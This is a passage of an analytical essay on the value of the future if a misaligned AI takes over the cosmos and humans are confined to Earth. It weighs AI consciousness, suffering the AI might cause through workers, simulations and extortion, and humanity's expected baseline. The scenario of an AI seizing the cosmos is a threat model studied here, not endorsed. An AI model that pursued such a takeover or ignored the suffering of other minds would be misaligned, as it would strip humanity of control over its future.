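Partly human values could also lead to bad outcomes. Some humans are sadistic, and many more accept the misery of farm animals because they like meat. An AI with a distorted version of human concerns would be more likely than a squiggle maker to create minds that matter morally, and so more likely to create suffering as well as happiness.

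### Whether anyone is there to benefit

The evidence about consciousness in machines is mostly indirect. Barnett points out that many people consider octopuses conscious, although their last common ancestor with humans was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago. If octopuses are conscious, consciousness has evolved at least twice. But octopuses, like humans, are animals with bodies to protect, so they are weak evidence about minds that never had to stay alive. Barnett also says that some leading theories explain consciousness in terms of kinds of information processing that advanced AIs would probably share. One is global workspace theory, which holds that a mental state is conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialized processes at once.

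AI systems' statements about themselves help even less. Language models learn to talk about feelings from human writing, and developers then train them in how to describe themselves, so a model would probably produce similar sentences whether or not it felt anything. People also readily see minds where there are none. Soares mentions that they imagine rich inner lives for stick figures in comic strips, and Christiano expects developers to be able to build AIs that are especially good at winning sympathy.

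Bradley and Saad (2024) argue in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* that if developers create AIs that merit moral consideration, they will find it extremely hard to avoid both losing control of them and mistreating them. This problem arises before any takeover but may also affect what comes after. If the AI that takes the cosmos descends from systems whose welfare nobody knew how to assess, people on Earth may never learn whether its civilization is flourishing or miserable.

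Even if we knew everything about the AI's experiences, we still couldn't settle *q*, because theories of wellbeing disagree about what to count. Barnett notes that if wellbeing means having your preferences satisfied, consciousness may not matter much, so an unconscious AI that wanted paperclips and got them might count as well off. Forethought describes "happiness machines" that feel constant bliss but have no real autonomy or growth. A cosmos full of them might have a *q* near 1 if only pleasure matters, and near 0 if a good life also needs friendship, knowledge and achievement.

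The length of the lives the AI creates could change the sign of *q*. An AI might start a digital worker for a single task and delete it a minute later. On the total view, a happy minute adds a little value, but on a critical-level view that measures wellbeing over a whole life, such a short life may fall below the threshold however pleasant it is. A cosmos full of these happy workers could then be worse than an empty one.

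### How the AI could make the cosmos worse than empty

Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (2014) describes a rogue AI that colonizes the galaxy and makes remarkable advances in science and engineering, but may not care whether less powerful creatures suffer. Such an AI could cause immense suffering without intending to.

The AI's workers are the most obvious source of suffering. To carry out its projects, the AI might build enormous numbers of robots and software agents. Animals evolved to be guided by pain, perhaps because nothing simpler works, and the AI might control its workers the same way if that were most efficient. Humans have empathy partly because their ancestors depended on one another, but an AI that controls everything wouldn't depend on anyone, so it might have no empathy for its workers. Suffering might be widespread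 in the AI's software if fairly simple algorithms can suffer, but rare if suffering requires a particular kind of self-model.

A mature AI could probably leave most of the pain out of its workers, as human engineers could with digital minds. But an indifferent AI would do so only if the less painful design were at least as efficient.

Simulations could be another source of suffering. An AI might simulate the histories of other species to predict how the civilizations it meets will behave. If the simulated people are conscious, their wars and famines would cause real suffering. But the AI might not need to simulate many people. For his own scheme, Christiano suggests that simulators could predict what the modern world would do without ever running more than 100,000 people.

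A civilization in a conflict might cause suffering deliberately. For example, it might threaten to torture simulated minds unless another civilization gave up territory, and then carry out the threat. Soares expects advanced civilizations to trade instead of fighting, since both would have reached the limits of technology and neither could easily destroy the other. This is a stronger reason to doubt that they would go to war than to doubt that they would use extortion, because extortion requires only computers to run the simulated minds and a target that cares about their suffering.

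Greenblatt's point about deliberate effort also applies to suffering. An AI that caused pain by accident would probably cause far less of it per unit of computing than one that was trying to, so *q* is unlikely to be anywhere near −1 unless some agent aims at suffering. But a *q* of −10⁻¹² would still outweigh 10²⁰ happy Earths. Earth catches only about a two-billionth of the Sun's light, so a single star system of suffering, as intense as the best lives are good, would outweigh about two billion perfect Earths. For people who care only about preventing suffering, *q* can't be higher than 0, so no use of the cosmos would be better than squiggles.

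### Positive, zero and negative cases

The table shows how *f* changes with the AI's behavior if people use Earth perfectly. The linear column uses Earth's share of the light from 10²² Suns. The bounded columns use the hyperbolic tangent for both goods and bads, with Earth again producing 1.1 units of good.

| What the AI does with the cosmos | Linear view | Bounded, goods and bads totalled separately | Bounded, totalled jointly |
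|---|---|---|---|
| Uses all of it a hundredth as well as possible | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Makes nothing of value | 5 × 10⁻³² | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Makes nothing of value, except one star system of suffering | −10⁻²² | −0.20 | −1.00 |
| Uses it a hundredth as well as possible, except one star system of suffering | 0.01 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

On the bounded views, Earth matters a lot if the AI makes nothing of value, but much less if it fills the cosmos with anything good. Even if the AI's use of the cosmos were only a hundredth as good as the best possible use, it would be far more than enough to reach the ceiling on value, so the AI's civilization would supply nearly all attainable value even if Earth were empty.

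A single star system of suffering contains about 2.4 billion units of bads, which brings the hyperbolic tangent almost exactly to its limit of 1. With separate totalling, *f* is then 0.80 − 1, or −0.20. People confined to Earth have less good to cancel than the solar-system utopia in Forethought's calculation, so suffering on the scale of one planet, or about one part in 2 × 10³¹ of the starlight, would reduce the value of their future to 0. If badness has no limit, the star system of suffering lowers *f* in the third row to roughly −2.4 billion under either method of totalling.

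In the last row, an AI that does some good can produce a lower-scoring future than one that does none, which reverses the usual preference. With separate totalling, the future scores 0.80 if the AI fills the cosmos with squiggles, but 0 if it builds a mostly happy civilization that contains one star system of misery.

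## What humanity would have achieved in control of the cosmos

The surviving share *f* exaggerates the loss from confinement because it compares confinement with the future humanity would reach if things went exceptionally well. Someone who loses a lottery ticket loses what the ticket was worth, which is much less than the jackpot. Similarly, a humanity confined to Earth loses what it would probably have made of the cosmos. The human baseline *h* measures this, so *f*/*h* is a fairer guide to the loss.

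By Forethought's definition, only about one future in 10,000 is as good as the best feasible one, so *h* could be far below 1. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* reports that MacAskill, in *What We Owe the Future*, put the expected value of the future, given survival, below 1% of what it might be. New arguments later moved his estimate close to 10%, and closer analysis brought it back to between 5% and 10%. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) treats 0.5, 0.05 and 0.01 as reasonable estimates. All these figures assume that humanity also avoids later catastrophes.

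The baseline that matters for confinement may be lower than these averages, because a world that loses control of its AI is probably badly run in other ways. In one of Forethought's examples, the world is equally likely to be well run, with an expected value of 0.19 and a 2% risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with an expected value of 0.01 and a 38% risk. The average value is 0.10. But 95% of the catastrophes happen in the badly run world, so the average catastrophe destroys a future worth only 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.19, or 0.019. The baseline could also be higher than the averages, because if computers can do far more with each operation than people now think, takeover is more likely and the cosmos could hold more value. Forethought finds the argument for a lower baseline stronger, though debatable.

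### How one mistake could lose most of the value

A single low score ruins the future in Forethought's example, where value is the product of six factors:

0.94 × 0.98 × 0.03 × 0.89 × 0.99 × 0.87 ≈ 0.02

The other five factors multiply to about 0.71. Multiplying by the remaining score of 0.03 lowers the total to about 0.02, a loss of 97% of what this civilization would otherwise have achieved. Even if the other five factors were perfect, the total would be only 0.03.

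The low score could come from how humanity treats digital minds. If people owned such minds as they own software today, most of the population might live much worse lives than they could have. But letting digital minds outvote humans would be a disaster on views that give special importance to human values. Impatience could also lower the score. A civilization that discounted the future by 2% a year would give a life a thousand years away about one 500-millionth of the weight of a life today, and might use up resources that could have supported far more people later.

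The people living in such a future might see nothing wrong with it. Forethought points out that most people since the invention of farming have lived in societies with slavery, the subjugation of women or similar wrongs, and that even the victims often didn't see these as wrong. Greater wealth won't necessarily fix such mistakes, since they come from what people believe and want.

Errors add up quickly. If each of five factors is an independent random number between 0 and 1, the average future scores 0.03 and the best in 10,000 scores about 0.64, so *h*, the ratio of the two, is about 0.05. With ten factors, *h* is about 0.009.

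This toy model probably underestimates *h*. A wise society would tend to do well on several factors at once. If all five factors always had the same score, *h* would be about 0.17. People also try to get these things right, whereas the model draws the scores at random. But the model shows that *h* can be small even if no single factor is likely to be terrible.

### How far the best uses of resources exceed the rest

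People might also avoid every serious mistake and still use the cosmos in ways that are merely pleasant. How much value they would lose depends on how much better the best uses are. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi rate each use that future people are likely to make of resources by its value per unit of resources. They exclude uses that are worthless or harmful, as well as excellent uses, which they define as at least 90% as good as the 99.9th percentile. They say "extremity of the best" is true if the average value of the remaining uses is less than a thousandth of the average value of the very best.

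Whether the claim is true depends on what people are likely to do. Almost all possible arrangements of matter are worthless, but that doesn't show that people would choose worthless ones. General Motors makes cars even though almost all possible arrangements of metal aren't cars.

Some of the evidence comes from extreme experiences. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. Dostoevsky said something similar about the moments of bliss his epilepsy brought. But perceived brightness and loudness grow only with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, and some evidence suggests that pleasant feelings do too. This may hold only within one kind of experience, though. MacAskill and Assadi suggest that holding newborn twins may be less than twice as good as holding one baby, while either could be many orders of magnitude better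 than eating ice cream.

MacAskill and Assadi also offer a choice between a guaranteed ten years as good as the best experiences of your life and a gamble with a 0.1% chance of ten years of the best possible experience and a 99.9% chance of ten years that are neutral overall. Anyone who prefers the guarantee is treating the best possible experience as less than a thousand times as good as the best they have known. MacAskill and Assadi think the guarantee is better or not clearly worse, which counts against the claim. But people may be unable to imagine what other minds could feel, and human brains did not evolve to be as happy as possible. If wellbeing consists of satisfied preferences or objective goods such as beauty, there is even less evidence. They conclude that we should be agnostic.

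This verdict is compatible with Forethought's view that a few uses of the cosmos are far better than most. If ordinary good uses were a tenth as good as the best, most futures would fall well short of their potential, but the test would still fail by a factor of 100. Filling half the cosmos with those ordinary uses would give an *h* of 0.05. If the test succeeds, however, even filling the whole cosmos with ordinary good uses would add less than 0.001 to *h*, so *h* would depend almost entirely on how much of the cosmos went to the best uses.

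### Whether people would come to agree

Much of the cosmos might go to the best uses if people came to agree on what those were. Forethought expects advanced AI to make moral inquiry far easier. Each person could run billions of simulated inquiries, each covering millions of years of thought. Many apparent moral disputes are also disputes about facts. Two people may disagree about legalizing euthanasia, for example, only because they expect it to have different consequences.

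But agreement today may be a poor guide to agreement later. People with very different values all favor health and wealth, because both are useful for almost any purpose. Once everyone has plenty of both, they will have to decide what to do with them, and a life designed for the most pleasure may look nothing like one designed to satisfy the most preferences. Forethought compares moral reflection to walking. Two people who start from the same spot will still be close together after 10 meters, whichever way they go, but after 100 miles even a slight difference in direction will have put them far apart.

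Moral progress doesn't settle the matter either. We judge the past by modern values, so history naturally seems to have moved toward them. A total utilitarian might also dispute how much progress there has been. If American women had never averaged fewer than four children each, more than a billion people would now be enjoying the country's prosperity. Some past progress also came from mistreated groups protesting on their own behalf. Chickens can't do this, and designers could build digital workers that never would.

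Forethought's main argument against moral convergence applies whether or not moral truths exist. If they exist, they may be so alien that people wouldn't care about them after learning them, or would avoid learning them to keep their present aims. If they don't exist, people who start with different views have little reason to reach the same ones. Even two people who became classical utilitarians would still have to agree on which physical structures produce pleasure most efficiently and which of countless unfamiliar experiences are best.

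This is a good argument against expecting near-universal agreement, but a reasonably high *h* requires only that people with good values get a substantial share of the cosmos and that everyone else does little harm.

### Trade, threats and surplus wealth

A minority with good values could also trade for more resources. Suppose most people want a common-sense utopia, while a few total utilitarians want as many happy lives as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way and leave the other galaxies to the utilitarians, and both groups would get nearly everything they wanted. Groups can also share resources. For example, people who value bliss and people who value wisdom might agree to create beings that have a great deal of both.

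Trade helps much less when several groups each want as much of the cosmos as possible. For example, two religions that each want to fill it with temples to their own god have little to offer each other. The starting share of people with the right values then matters most, and Forethought makes a rough guess at it. If one person in 100 is altruistic, altruists might make up about one in ten of the people whose desire for resources never levels off. If half of these altruists had the right values, and everyone with such a desire held equal resources, *h* would be about 0.05.

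Bargaining also allows extortion, and groups might sometimes carry out threats to create suffering. If 1% of all resources went to carrying out the worst threats and the other 99% to the best uses, *h* would still be 0.98, assuming bads weigh the same as goods. But if people used only 5% of resources well, the same threats would cut *h* from 0.05 to 0.04. If bads weighed a hundred times as much as goods, *h* would be negative in both cases.

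Great wealth might increase the share that goes to moral goals. Most people's personal wants level off as they get richer, while their wish to do good may not. Suppose someone gets 1,000 × ln *x* units of satisfaction from spending *x* units of wealth on herself, and one unit of satisfaction from each unit of wealth she spends on moral goals. She spends her first 1,000 units of wealth on herself and everything after that on moral goals, so with a million units she gives away 99.9%. On this argument, even people who care only slightly about doing good would devote nearly all of a vast fortune to it.

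MacAskill and Assadi accept that most resources may go to whatever people never tire of, but doubt that this will be what is good. Some people might want to live as long as possible, others to collect galaxies as people now collect stamps, and others to build endless temples. Someone who wants to be the richest would be content once they were, but a society of such people could compete forever.

Giving by today's rich is only weak evidence for the argument. Forethought estimates that billionaires own about $16 trillion and give away $50 billion a year, or 6% of the income their wealth would earn at a 5% return. Because they reinvest so much of that income, their giving may be 20 to 50% of what they spend. If they or their heirs eventually give away what they are saving, the 6% figure understates their generosity.

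Patience could have a similar effect to wealth. Paul Christiano has argued that people who care most about the distant future will save more and shape later generations more, and so will come to control most resources. Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, replies that fanatics care about the distant future too. His model borrows an equation from evolutionary game theory, in which a group's share of the population grows whenever it spreads faster than average:

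d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = *x*ᵢ(*g*ᵢ − *ḡ*)

Here *x*ᵢ is the group's share, *g*ᵢ is its growth rate and *ḡ* is the average growth rate. In one run, patient people with good values start at 1% of the population with a growth rate of 1.5. Fanatics start at 0.2% with a rate of 1.8, and everyone else has a rate of 1. The patient group's share rises to just over 20%, then falls as the fanatics take over. After 20 units of time, it is back to about 1%.

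Crawford doesn't predict this outcome, and thinks it implausible that either group would always spread faster. Nobody has a principled way to estimate the rates over thousands of years, so he concludes that we should be deeply uncertain whether the future will be good. Selection also takes time, and there would be little time for it if people divided up space soon after developing advanced AI.

### Whether humans would lose control anyway

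The baseline assumes that humans who avoid this takeover keep control of the cosmos. Barnett (2026) doubts this in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, arguing that preventing one takeover may only postpone the loss. As Denkenberger replied in a comment on the essay, even a one-in-a-billion chance of lasting control would leave astronomical stakes.

The arithmetic supports Denkenberger. Let *L* be the probability that human control lasts if humanity avoids this takeover, and suppose that any AI that takes over later uses the cosmos as well as this one would. The expected value of avoiding the takeover now is then

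*L*·*h* + (1 − *L*)·*q*

plus whatever humans achieve before losing control. That last part is tiny. If they held the whole solar system for a million years and then lost everything, they would have used about 10⁻²⁴ of all the light that stars in the reachable universe will emit. With *h* at 0.1, the chance of lasting control is worth more than this whenever *L* is above 10⁻²³. At Denkenberger's one in a billion, it is worth 10⁻¹⁰, or 10¹⁴ times as much.

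An *L* anywhere near 10⁻²³ would be hard to justify, since an aligned AI could presumably hold the cosmos for humans as securely as a misaligned AI could hold it for itself. MacAskill and Assadi think some lasting lock-in of values or institutions this century is at least as likely as extinction.

More broadly, Barnett doubts any forecast that covers billions of years, since experts can't even agree on what a housing policy will do in 20 or 30 years. Yet he accepts that deflecting a large asteroid would make it more likely that life from Earth settles the cosmos, which is also a claim about the very distant future. So the disagreement is over whether human control would be as lasting as survival.

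A low *L* weakens the case against confinement if the AI's works have some value. With *L* at 0.01, *h* at 0.1 and *q* at 0.001, avoiding the takeover is worth about 0.002 and confinement about 0.001, so confinement would preserve about half of the value people could have expected.

### What the baseline changes

The table gives *f*/*h* on a linear view, assuming that human control would last and that people confined to Earth use it perfectly.

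| AI efficiency *q* | *h* = 0.5 | *h* = 0.1 | *h* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 10⁻³¹ | 5 × 10⁻³¹ | 5 × 10⁻³⁰ |
| −0.001 | −0.002 | −0.01 | −0.1 |

If the AI makes nothing of value, Earth preserves only a tiny fraction of the expected value, even if we are pessimistic about humanity. Lowering *h* from 0.5 to 0.01 makes that fraction 50 times larger, but it is still near 10⁻³⁰. For Earth alone to preserve 1% of the expected value, *h* would have to be about 5 × 10⁻³⁰. An *h* that small is conceivable only if the good and bad that humans did across the cosmos almost exactly canceled out. If the bad outweighed the good, *h* would be negative, and confining people to Earth would be an improvement.

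If *q* is 0.001 and *h* is 0.01, a tenth of the expected value survives, almost all of it from the AI. Earth contributes about one part in 2 × 10²⁸, so the ratio would be practically the same if the planet were empty. On a linear view, a low baseline therefore matters only if *q* is positive, except when *h* is negative or almost exactly zero.

Many reasons for a low *h* also lower *q*. If the best uses of resources are a thousand times better than ordinary ones, an AI with ordinary aims would miss them just as humans would, and *f*/*h* might not change. The ratio rises only if the problem is specific to humans, for example if humans want to own galaxies and the AI doesn't.

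Similarly, some reasons to expect a high *h* may also be reasons to expect a higher *q*. If moral truths attract any mind that thinks for long enough, they might attract the AI too. For *h* to be high while *q* stays near zero, humans would have to converge on good values that an AI trained on their writing doesn't adopt. Humans might converge because they share a human nature, but Forethought considers this less plausible, since those shared preferences leave so many questions open. *q* could also stay near zero if the AI understood the moral truth perfectly well but kept making squiggles.

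On a bounded view, a low baseline can make confinement to Earth better than the future people could have expected, even if the AI makes nothing of value. If a happy Earth is worth 0.8, and humans in control of the cosmos could expect only 0.5 because of threats, wars and mistreated digital minds, then *f*/*h* is 1.6. Confinement would still be worse than the best future they could have hoped for.
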